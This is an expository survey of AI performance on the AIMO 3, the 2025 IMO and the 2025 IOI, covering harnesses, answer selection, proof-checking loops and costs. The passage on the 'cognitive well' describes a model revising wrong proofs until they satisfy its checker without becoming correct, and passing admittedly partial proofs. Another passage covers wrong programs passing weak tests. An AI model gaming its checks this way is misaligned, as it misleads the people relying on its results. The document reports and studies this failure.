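The third competition, AIMO 3, allowed five hours on one H100 chip and used new problems, from national olympiad to IMO level. Open teams now had a much stronger starting point, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. By 1 December 2025 the leaderboard showed a score of 38 of 50, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a post on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. The post gave the prize for reaching 47 as $1,589,248.

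Nobody reached 47, according to *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by a Sakana AI engineer who took part. The highest public leaderboard score Nitarach recorded was 46. As in the second competition, a separate, private set of 50 problems decided the prizes. This time, Kaggle ran each entry on that set twice and averaged the results. *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026) reports that Sakana AI's team scored 43 on the public set and 41.5 on the private one.

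Nitarach reports running gpt-oss-120b as released, with no further training. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt could write and run Python code. The harness stopped early if four attempts agreed, and otherwise took a vote that gave confident attempts more weight. This setup averaged 39.3 over 21 runs on a single chip. At the same illustrative rent of $3 an hour, it cost about 30 cents per problem. o3-preview had scored 43 on an easier set, at up to $1 per problem. The two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gap seen in March 2025 had closed within a year.

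He then tried to improve the score by changing everything except the model. Prompting different attempts with different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, didn't help. With a prompt that asked for code first, the model scored 41, then 38 and 34 when he repeated the run. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b cut the average to 31. Giving the small model 32 attempts per problem instead of eight lowered its score to 26, because each attempt then had less time.

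The experiments support his conclusion that the model mattered far more than the prompt. His explanation for it is weaker. He argues that varied prompts couldn't help because the attempts were already uncorrelated, and he reports a slightly negative correlation on all 19 problems for which he could calculate one. For a problem with v correct answers in N attempts, he estimates the correlation as

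ρ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)], where p = v/N

Substituting v = pN reduces this to −1/(N − 1). The formula gives −0.143 for any problem with eight attempts and −0.5 for any problem with three, whatever the model did. Both are among the values he reports, so these values don't show whether the attempts were independent.

The organisers' tests suggest that the main obstacle is choosing the correct answer from many attempts. Nitarach quotes their finding that gpt-oss-120b produced at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 private problems with 20 attempts per problem, and on about 49 with 100 attempts. Only one problem across the public and private sets remained unsolved. Nitarach's best run under contest conditions scored 42, which is 3.5 below the 20-attempt figure, and his average run was about six below it. Some of that difference may be because his scores are from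 the public set, and some because he used eight attempts instead of 20.

Yoshihara's team at Sakana AI compared voting with coverage on 285 recent problems with whole-number answers, using gpt-oss-120b with access to code. A single attempt was right 72.6% of the time, and a vote among eight attempts was right 77.9% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems where at least one of 16 attempts was right, was 92.3%. Here too, coverage has the advantage of 16 attempts against eight for voting, but the model and the problems are the same.

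The team then trained the model for ten passes on about 22,000 solutions written by other open-weight models. Accuracy rose to 73.4% on single attempts and 78.6% with voting, but coverage dropped to 90.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training, had a similar effect. Training made the model somewhat more consistent but did not enable it to solve more problems. Yoshihara's team also tried to improve how answers were selected. GenSelect offered a potential gain of eight points but gave erratic results. Another method, which asks the model to combine several complete solutions into a better one, needed too much room in the prompt.

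The five-hour limit constrained all of this. Without special software, the team's model took 342 minutes on a practice set of 50 problems. They cut this to 253 minutes with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. They used the saved time to run the model at the setting that gave the best answers, and had none left for elaborate ways of choosing among solutions.

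Luck also affected the ranking. Kaggle presented the problems one at a time in random order, so a system had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing which problems would follow. Nakago argues that this favoured erratic systems over steady ones with a higher average, because only the few highest scores win prizes. In his simulation, if 200 teams submit an erratic system, about four of them reach 45. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 teams entered AIMO 3. The top scores on such a leaderboard are the best of many attempts, so someone who downloads the winning system should expect it to do somewhat worse.

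### From numbers to proofs

A correct number can also come from faulty reasoning. Štefánik and colleagues are studying this by varying the numbers in AIMO problems, such as the side lengths of a triangle, and checking whether a model that solved the original also solves the variants. They report that such changes can systematically mislead even strong models, including GPT 5.2. For their own contest, they are keeping secret 30 problems provided by the AIMO 3 organisers, and entries run on their servers without an internet connection.

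In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a competition that asks for proofs instead. Experts grade solutions to six IMO-style problems. Entrants may start only from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, whose developers release their training data and methods as well as the parameters. That excludes gpt-oss-120b and most of the strongest open-weight models, so the results will be better evidence of what fully open research can achieve than of what the best downloadable model can do.

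The $5 million grand prize appears to be still unclaimed. Winning it would take full proofs, as the IMO requires.

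## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: unreleased winners and public models that missed bronze

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an internal model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing full proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Both models scored 35 of 42, exactly the gold threshold, by solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. The best public model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 on the same problems, below the 19 needed for bronze.

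Later that month two researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also solve five of the six problems when run in a loop that checked and corrected its proofs. If so, the laboratories' lead came largely from the procedure used to run their models, which outsiders can copy.

### Two golds, with different graders

At the 2024 IMO, Google scored 28 points with two specialised systems. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that in 2025 a single model read the official problem statements and finished within the 4.5-hour sessions. The model was an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. Google had trained it further on theorem-proving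 data, given it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, two days before Google. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post by OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or internet access. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, and another researcher there said the team had done "very little IMO-specific work". But Wei and his colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that they had made a push specifically for the IMO, and OpenAI had trained the model on carefully selected mathematical data.

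There is little reason to doubt Google's or OpenAI's score. The coordinators who mark the students' work also marked Google's proofs. OpenAI did not take part officially, but three former IMO medallists graded its proofs independently and then agreed on every score, according to the round-up *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI also published its proofs, so others could check them. An IMO coordinator read some of the proofs from both laboratories and found them complete, though OpenAI's were in strange English (*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*).

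It is much less clear how the systems reached those scores. In late June 2025, shortly before the contest, Joseph Myers proposed two rules for marking AI entries, in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025). The first was that the IMO's own coordinators should do the marking, and the second was that a system that makes several attempts should itself choose which to submit. Google's entry met the first rule, but OpenAI's did not. Outsiders cannot tell whether either met the second. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organization could not validate the methods, the amount of compute or whether humans had been involved, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

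Neither lab disclosed how many candidate solutions its system wrote, how many tokens it used or what the run cost. OpenAI's Noam Brown said only that the model "thinks for hours". One commentator quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* guessed that a run had cost over $1 million, but gave no figures to support this.

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, explained why such details matter. If a team leader let six students work on each problem together, steered them towards promising approaches and submitted only their best solution, students who might miss bronze under normal rules could reliably win gold. Tao concluded that comparisons between AI systems mean little unless someone other than the competing teams sets the test method. His warning also applies to the experiments with public models.

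### MathArena's test of public models

Balunovic and colleagues run MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests within hours or days. For the IMO, they repeated their knockout tournament of 32 proofs four times on each problem. Each model therefore wrote 768 proofs, but humans graded only the 24 tournament winners. Two judges marked each winner independently, without knowing which model had written it. They had to write their own marking scheme because contests usually don't publish theirs.

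| Model | Average points, out of 42 | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (released after the contest) | 16.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | $15 |

One run covers all six problems, so Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $18 per problem, or 56 cents per candidate solution, including the judging. More expensive models did not reliably score better. Grok 4 cost the most and came second to last, partly because many of its proofs gave an answer with hardly any explanation.

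These scores include a large benefit from selection. One judge looked briefly at some of the proofs that had lost in the tournaments, found many very weak, and estimated that without selection the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points. If that is right, best-of-many selection at least tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. But tournaments can only pick from finished proofs, so they can't fix a proof that has one repairable gap.

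### A loop that repairs its own proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, set out to repair such gaps. They noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call, and that it nearly always used them all on its first draft. Their harness spreads the work over many calls to the same model:

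1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all and tells the model to report only partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves the draft, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. Under a different prompt, it checks the proof line by line. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support.
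4. It can then review this list and remove mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the proof to deal with the remaining complaints, and the harness returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one whose serious errors persist.

Any one pass through this loop may fail, so Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly. They reported complete proofs of Problems 1 to 5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later from Grok 4 and GPT-5. None of the three models solved Problem 6.

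Critics first objected that the prompt in the original experiments gave Gemini hints, telling it to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Of the five solved problems, these were the two on which Gemini had scored lowest in MathArena's test, averaging 1.0 and 0.0 points out of 7. Induction is also the central step in a standard solution to Problem 1, so that hint gave away a good part of the answer. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else in the code, and still obtained proofs. This largely answers the objection, although they said the new runs took more computation and didn't say how much.

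They also did not say how many runs they made. A model that rarely succeeds will probably solve a problem at least once in enough runs, so reporting only the successes can make a low success rate look like mastery.

Huang and Yang named no outside graders. Their team said it had checked the solutions carefully, and they published every proof in full. The published proofs make the result easier to verify than a bare score, but the team's own check is weaker evidence than marks from IMO coordinators.

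MathArena independently tested the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The contest took place after the code's release, so nobody could have tuned the loop to its problems. The loop raised the model's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 participants.

### Reliability or a new ability?

If a public model could produce the same five proofs, perhaps the internal models had only become better at something AI could already do. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) made this argument using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The table lists his ratings beside the average scores, out of 7, from MathArena's test.

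| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Each internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. In 2025, for only the second time since 2000, five problems were rated 25 or below for difficulty. The other, Problem 6, was extremely hard, and only six of the 630 contestants earned full marks on it, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google's AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US olympiad by May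 2025. No 2025 IMO problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the new models had no chance to show a new ability there.

Epoch AI thought the results did show reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. If a model solves each of the five problems independently with probability r, it solves all five, and wins gold, with probability r^5. A model that can solve every such problem, but only half the time, would therefore win gold about 3% of the time. An even chance of gold requires r to be about 87%.

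The public scores on Problems 3, 4 and 5 fit this account well. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four runs and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. The scores on Problems 1 and 2 fit less well. The six public models submitted 24 proofs of Problem 2, and only Grok 4 earned any credit, averaging 0.3 points. None solved Problem 1, the easiest for humans. Epoch AI suggested that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes Problem 1 simple, and that the internal models had needed extra time to find an algebraic solution instead.

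The later proofs by Huang and Yang show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could eventually solve both problems. So Epoch AI's conclusion holds if a model's ability includes whatever it can produce given enough attempts. That definition is less useful to someone who has to pay for the attempts, because a proof that appears once in a thousand tries is worth little without a cheap and trustworthy way to recognise it.

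### How much of the gap was in the model?

Answering this requires more problems, including hard ones. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of system on 30 advanced proof problems: 18 new, six altered from the 2024 IMO and six from the 2025 US olympiad. Human experts marked every proof out of 7. Luong and colleagues ran the Huang and Yang loop from its published code, with at most 30 rounds of correction per run and up to 100 runs in parallel.

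| System | All 30 problems | 18 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single call | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Huang and Yang loop | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Deep Think, public version | 37.6% | 31.7% |
| Deep Think, internal gold-medal version | 65.7% | 61.1% |

The loop appeared to close the whole gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the internal models at the IMO, but it closed only 7 of 48 percentage points on this test. Most of that gain came from the older contest problems, and the loop hardly helped on the new ones. Google designed this test and used it while developing the gold-medal model, which may have favoured that model, but the bias would have to be very large to explain a difference this large.

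The loop's main weakness was its checker. The loop returned solutions for 28 of the 30 problems, but its score of 24.8% means that at most seven were fully correct. At least 21 were therefore incomplete or wrong, even though each had passed five checks. Huang and Yang had observed that their checker seldom missed a critical error, but this evidently did not hold for harder problems.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble to a loophole in the prompts. The first prompt encourages honest partial results and the checking prompt tests whether each step is justified, so a sound proof of half the problem can pass. One accepted solution included the sentence "I have not found a complete solution." The paper also describes a more general trap, the "cognitive well", in which the model revises a wrong proof to satisfy the checker and makes it more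 convincing but still not correct.

Their own harness is meant to avoid this by testing the doubtful steps separately from the proof. It starts with about four solutions and a deliberately strict grader. If none passes, the model states the missing steps as separate conjectures. Fresh copies of the model that have not seen the original proof then try to prove and disprove each conjecture. A disproof shows that the original approach was wrong. The harness passes the settled results to the next round of solvers, except for one solver that always starts from scratch.

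With this harness, the same Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55% on the 30 problems. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The model scored 34.3% when Dang and colleagues removed the conjecture step and allowed up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full harness used on its hardest problem. Their budget figures imply about $40 per problem, compared with more than $300 for the Huang and Yang loop.

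On these figures, a better procedure closes roughly three-quarters of the gap between a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the internal gold-medal model, or about 37 of 48 points. This estimate is rough, partly because the 55% probably comes from an automatic grader, although human experts also found that the new harness more than doubled the older loop's score. Dang and colleagues could also refine their prompts on a benchmark that was already public. The remaining quarter may not all come from the model's training, because Google's system had its own procedure and an unknown amount of test-time compute.

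Most of the apparent gap probably came from the procedure, which the public did not have in July 2025. The best published loop of the time solved the five easier IMO problems, though the number of runs it needed is unknown, and it brought little improvement on harder problems. Outsiders first described a procedure that closed most of the gap with the same model in early 2026.

### When the public could repeat the result

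Google's first release was weaker than its contest system. On 1 August 2025, Google made a version of Deep Think available to subscribers of its Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* described this version as a faster variation of the gold-medal model and said it reached bronze level on the 2025 IMO in the company's own tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Ordinary subscribers still had the faster version in mid-September, as Breuer noted.

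In July, OpenAI's Wei said the company would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for "several months". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "many months", and the researcher Jerry Tworek expected a release around the end of the year. GPT-5 came out in August, but it was not that model, and it scored 16 points in MathArena's test, still below bronze.

By early 2026, outsiders could beat the gold-medal model using a publicly available one. In Dang and colleagues' harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.6% on the 30 advanced problems, at about $9 per problem, compared with 65.7% for the internal gold-medal model from the previous summer. Closed models sold as a service were therefore about seven months behind. DeepSeek had reported gold-level results for its open-weight DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025, but with far more computation.

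The newer models still depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.7% with it and 23.8% in a single call. A customer who ran the published harness could pass the 2025 gold-medal standard for a few dollars a problem, but a single call would still have fallen far short.

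## An open-weight model wins gold at the 2025 Informatics Olympiad

Outsiders caught up sooner in programming, where they could check much of a model's work by running it, than they did in proofs. In October 2025, about two months after OpenAI announced its gold-level score at the IOI, Samadi and colleagues reached gold on the same six problems with gpt-oss-120b, without further training. Their harness, GenCluster, scored 446.75 of 600 points. The gold threshold was 438.3, and OpenAI's system had scored 533.29. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Samadi and colleagues published the method in full, so readers can work out what each part of the harness contributed and roughly what the run cost.

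### The same model with only a few attempts

Without large-scale selection, gpt-oss-120b performed well but usually did not win gold. In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 informatics contests held between 2023 and 2025. On average, GPT-5 outscored 82% of the human contestants and gpt-oss-120b outscored 60%. Setting gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort to high raised its figure to 73%, which closed more than half of the gap with GPT-5 and put it just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 72%. At that setting, it won gold in half the contests, as often as GPT-5 did.

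These percentiles somewhat overstate the performance of all the models, because each model wrote eight programs per problem and Zou and colleagues counted the one with the highest true score. The results therefore measure coverage with eight candidates. Ficek and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b averaged 40.7%, or about 244 points, on a single attempt at the 2025 IOI problems. GenCluster added roughly 200 points to that, enough for 26th place. About the top twelfth of contestants win gold at the IOI.

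### From 195,000 programs to 300 submissions

The six problems have 39 subtasks between them. GenCluster handles each subtask separately, in five steps:

1. The model sees the problem with all information about the other subtasks removed, and writes 5,000 C++ programs. Each attempt may use up to 120,000 tokens. The harness discards programs that don't compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that generate random test inputs, and 100 validators that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The harness keeps an input if at least 75% of the validators accept it, and continues until it has 100 inputs.
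3. The harness runs every candidate on all 100 inputs and puts programs with identical outputs into one cluster. It drops a cluster if any of its outputs is empty, for example because of a crash.
4. The program with the longest reasoning represents its cluster in a tournament. Each representative plays ten games against randomly chosen opponents. In each game the model reads both programs, reasons about them and picks the better one. The harness ranks the clusters by their number of wins.
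5. The harness submits one program from each cluster in ranked order, then goes round again with further programs from the same clusters. It starts with the last subtask of a problem, usually the hardest, and moves on when a submission earns full marks. It stops after 50 submissions per problem.

The clustering follows OpenAI's o1-ioi, but the tournament replaces o1-ioi's learned scoring function and hand-tuned weights.

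As with AlphaCode's clusters, the generated inputs can show that two programs differ but not which is right. Adding more inputs makes the clusters purer, since a wrong program is less likely to match the correct ones on every input. But it also splits the pool into more, smaller clusters, which makes the ranking harder. Requiring only a 75% majority of the 100 validators lets the harness tolerate some faulty ones. If all 100 had to agree, a single faulty validator could block every input.

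### Why popular programs are a poor choice

Samadi and colleagues applied several selection rules to the same 5,000 candidates per subtask, each time with 50 submissions per problem.

| How the harness chose its submissions | Points |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs won a majority vote | 314.22 |
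| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by the model's average marks out of 10 | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Choosing the largest clusters, which had worked for AlphaCode in 2022, did no better here than choosing at random. Voting, which counts how many candidates produce each output, added only 14 points. Both methods fail when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and correct programs are rare on the hardest IOI subtasks.

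A tournament avoids this problem because it takes one program from each cluster, however many the cluster contains. How well it works depends on the judge's accuracy. For example, suppose that one of 1,000 clusters is correct, that each cluster plays ten games, and that the judge picks the correct program in 70% of that program's games and chooses at random between two wrong ones. The correct cluster wins seven games on average, but about 170 wrong clusters also win seven or more by luck, so they would rank level with it or above it. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the correct cluster wins nine games on average, and only about 11 wrong clusters win nine or more.

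The same arithmetic may explain why the selection gap widens as the pool grows. With 10,000 clusters instead of 1,000, about 110 wrong ones would win nine or more games by luck, while the limit would still be 50 submissions. Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but Samadi and colleagues found that the score hardly improved beyond ten games per cluster. They suggest the model had reached its limit as a judge. If a model consistently prefers neat wrong programs to untidy correct ones, playing more games won't correct that bias.

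Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored worse than choosing at random, although OpenAI had used nearly the same rule with o3 on the 2024 IOI and scored above the gold threshold. However, using reasoning length to pick each cluster's representative added 40 points. A plausible explanation is that the longest attempts in the whole pool include many in which the model was stuck. Programs within a cluster behave alike on the tests, so longer reasoning there may be more likely to reflect careful handling of unusual cases.

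In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program in the pool belonged to one of the top 50 clusters. This slightly overstates how well the ranking worked in practice, because the 50 submissions have to cover all the subtasks of a problem, six or seven on average. A program from the cluster ranked 40th may never be submitted. Some programs earn points on several subtasks at once, which partly makes up for this.

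### What ten times as many candidates bought

With 50 candidates per subtask, GenCluster scored 332.27. With 5,000, it scored 446.75. That is a gain of 114.48 points over two tenfold increases, or about 57 points for each:

score ≈ 332 + 57 × log₁₀(K/50), where K is the number of candidates per subtask

If this trend held, matching OpenAI's score of 533.29 would take about 33 times as many candidates, or more than 160,000 per subtask. The trend may not continue that far. It must end once the model has solved every subtask it can, and it will probably end earlier because the selection gap is growing.

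The 87-point difference was also spread unevenly across the problems. GenCluster matched OpenAI's system with full marks on one problem and beat it on another, by 87.66 to 75.29. About half of the difference came from one problem, on which GenCluster scored 22.09 and OpenAI's system scored 65. Generating more candidate solutions helps little on such a problem if the model lacks the main idea.

GenCluster cleared the gold threshold by only 8.45 points, in a single run with 5,000 candidates. When Ficek and colleagues ran a different harness of their own five times on the 2026 problems, its scores ranged over about 50 points. GenCluster may vary less because it draws on a much larger pool, but another run could well have ended just below gold. Samadi and colleagues also compared their selection rules on the same problems they used for the headline score, so some of their choices may suit this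 contest by chance. They ran the programs on the IOI's own graders under the official time and memory limits, but they did not compete live.

As of October 2025, winning gold with an open-weight model also depended on using gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained and released. Samadi and colleagues generated 5,000 candidates per subtask with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, and none would have reached gold even with unlimited submissions. Qwen3-235B did better than the other two with few candidates but gained less from additional ones. It also stopped improving when allowed more than about 48,000 tokens per attempt, whereas gpt-oss-120b kept improving up to its limit of 120,000.

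### What the run cost

GenCluster used about 14.6 billion tokens, half of them for ranking. Because gpt-oss-120b is open-weight, many companies offer it and compete on price. In May 2026, DeepInfra's *gpt-oss-120b* page listed $0.039 per million input tokens and $0.19 per million output tokens. LLM Reference's *gpt-oss-120b* (2026) listed end-of-June prices of $0.09 and $0.36 at Google, and $0.15 and $0.60 at Together, Fireworks and Groq. Cloudflare's *gpt-oss-120b* page listed $0.35 and $0.75 in July.

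Samadi and colleagues do not divide their token total into input and output, and output tokens cost two to five times as much as input tokens. Writing candidates uses almost entirely output tokens. The tournament that ranks them uses both, because the model reads the problem and two programs, then reasons about them. The table gives the cost if all 14.6 billion tokens are output, and the cost if all the ranking tokens are input.

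| Price per million tokens, input / output | All tokens as output | Ranking tokens as input |
|---|---|---|
| $0.039 / $0.19 | $2,800 | $1,700 |
| $0.09 / $0.36 | $5,300 | $3,300 |
| $0.15 / $0.60 | $8,800 | $5,500 |
| $0.35 / $0.75 | $11,000 | $8,000 |

The whole run would therefore have cost between $1,700 and $11,000 at mid-2026 prices, or roughly $280 to $1,800 per problem. The column that treats all tokens as output is probably closer, since the prompt asks the judge to reason step by step. If the totals leave out the problem statements, reading a 3,000-token statement 195,000 times would add only about $90 at $0.15 per million tokens. Running the candidate programs also costs money, since testing each on 100 inputs takes up to 19.5 million short runs, but these need only ordinary processors.

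The last points were by far the most expensive. At $0.60 per million tokens, assuming cost rises in proportion to the number of candidates, a run with 50 candidates per subtask costs about $90. Going from 50 to 500 costs another $790, or about $14 for each point gained. Going from 500 to 5,000 costs another $7,900, or about $140 per point. If the trend continued, reaching OpenAI's score would cost about $285,000 in total.

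Someone with their own hardware could pay less. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* estimated a cost of $0.011 per million tokens on an NVIDIA B200 chip, for a chat workload in which eight of every nine tokens are input. Input takes much less work to process than output, so applying that rate to the run gives too low a total, $160. Charging the whole cost to the output tokens gives about $0.10 per million and a total of about $1,450. On the same basis, one chip would need about 820 hours. Finishing within the contest's two five-hour sessions would take more than 80 chips, and probably more still, because generation is slower for very long solutions than for short chat replies.

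### Fewer candidates in 2026

NVIDIA's next harness needed far fewer candidate programs. GenCluster had generated separate programs for each subtask, but in 2026 Ficek and colleagues showed the model the whole problem and let it choose which subtask to work on. With 200 candidates in each of five rounds, they needed at most 6,000 programs for the six problems, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. Their larger model scored 502 on the 2025 problems, averaging about 90,000 tokens per program. Its total of about 540 million tokens was less than 4% of GenCluster's, although each token from the larger model costs more to produce.

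The new harness saved most of this by feeding the judge's scores back to the model instead of using an elaborate selector. In each round, it compared the text of the programs and submitted ten that differed as much as possible from one another, without running them on generated tests or holding a tournament. The larger model passed the gold threshold after three rounds, and the smaller 30-billion-parameter model after four.

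These results, unlike GenCluster's, may be contaminated. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b within days of the 2025 contest, too soon to have trained it on the problems. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 problems from their own training data but also trained their models on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which came out in 2026 and may have been trained on those problems. NVIDIA's live score at the 2026 IOI is therefore better evidence.

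Other developers have also reported gold on the 2025 problems. Ficek and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Nemotron-Cascade 2, which uses only three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Models have also improved at solving problems in a single attempt. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 66.0%, or about 396 points, with one attempt per problem. That is only 51 points below gpt-oss-120b's score with all its candidates and its tournament, though GLM-5.2 also came out after the problems were online.

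The best public models no longer need these methods for the IOI. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) lists scores on problems from three years of the contest. Each model works as an agent that can compile and test its code, but submits a single program and gets no feedback from the judge. By the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100%. Argon's score includes the 2026 problems, which the IOI published after Google had trained the model. GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 68%.

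### Coverage without a way to use it

Selection still matters for the hardest problems a model can solve, where correct answers are rare. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew attention to this in *Large Language Monkeys* (July 2024), which came out before the first reasoning models. They had models attempt mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each.

Coverage kept rising over the whole range. For many models and tasks, they could describe it with the formula

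c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of candidates, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both constants are negative here, so coverage approaches 100% as k grows, but slowly. On one set of competition-style mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17.1% unsolved after 100 attempts and 1.56% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase therefore cut the unsolved share to a little under a third.

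The unsolved share falls this slowly because the easy problems are solved first. For the same reason, a score can rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase, as GenCluster's did between its smallest and largest runs.

Most of this coverage was useless without a way to recognise the correct answers. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000 on the same mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Both methods levelled off at about 100 attempts.

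Brown and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that better selectors were possible. They read 105 solutions to simpler word problems, all with correct final answers, and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, so the model had usually not just guessed the number, even on problems it rarely solved. A selector that reads the reasoning could therefore use evidence that voting leaves out. GenCluster's tournament is an example, and its score was still rising at 5,000 candidates. The levelling off in 2024 seems to have been caused by weaknesses in the selectors used then rather than by a general limit.

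When a program could check the answers, extra attempts directly increased the number of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for the fixes, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. But on 11.3% of the problems, the tests were unreliable, and the same fix could pass on one run and fail on the next.

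### The ceiling set by an imperfect check

A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers puts a limit on what repeated attempts can achieve, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed. Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p, and wrong but able to pass the check with probability f. Assume the check never rejects a correct candidate. If a harness keeps generating candidates until one passes, the chance that the accepted one is correct is

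p / (p + f)

This formula does not depend on the number of attempts. If p is 1% and f is 0.5%, one in three accepted answers is wrong, so more attempts would never let this model match a stronger one that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of those programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Typical faults were failing on an empty list or taking too long on large inputs. Several of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with infinite attempts.

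They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one does harm c. Accepting a program that passes is worthwhile on average only if p is greater than c × f, so in the example above c must be less than 2. On a mixture of tasks, each further attempt is less worthwhile, because the model soon solves the easy tasks and the remaining ones have a lower p relative to f. When c was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the experiment, even if computation was free, and when c was high enough it was zero.

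The numbers come from 2024 models on simple tasks with fairly limited tests, and they varied considerably. For the Code Llama models, wrong programs accumulated slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues did not test harnesses that keep improving a program after it has passed. The ceiling itself follows from arithmetic and applies to any harness that accepts the first program to pass, but a better check can raise it.

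The IOI largely removes this ceiling, because its hidden tests are thorough and the only penalty for a wrong submission is using up one of the 50. GenCluster therefore only had to include a correct program among its submissions. Without such a judge, GenCluster would depend on the tests it generates. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that these tests can miss errors, so a program that fails only in a rare case can end up in the same cluster as correct ones.

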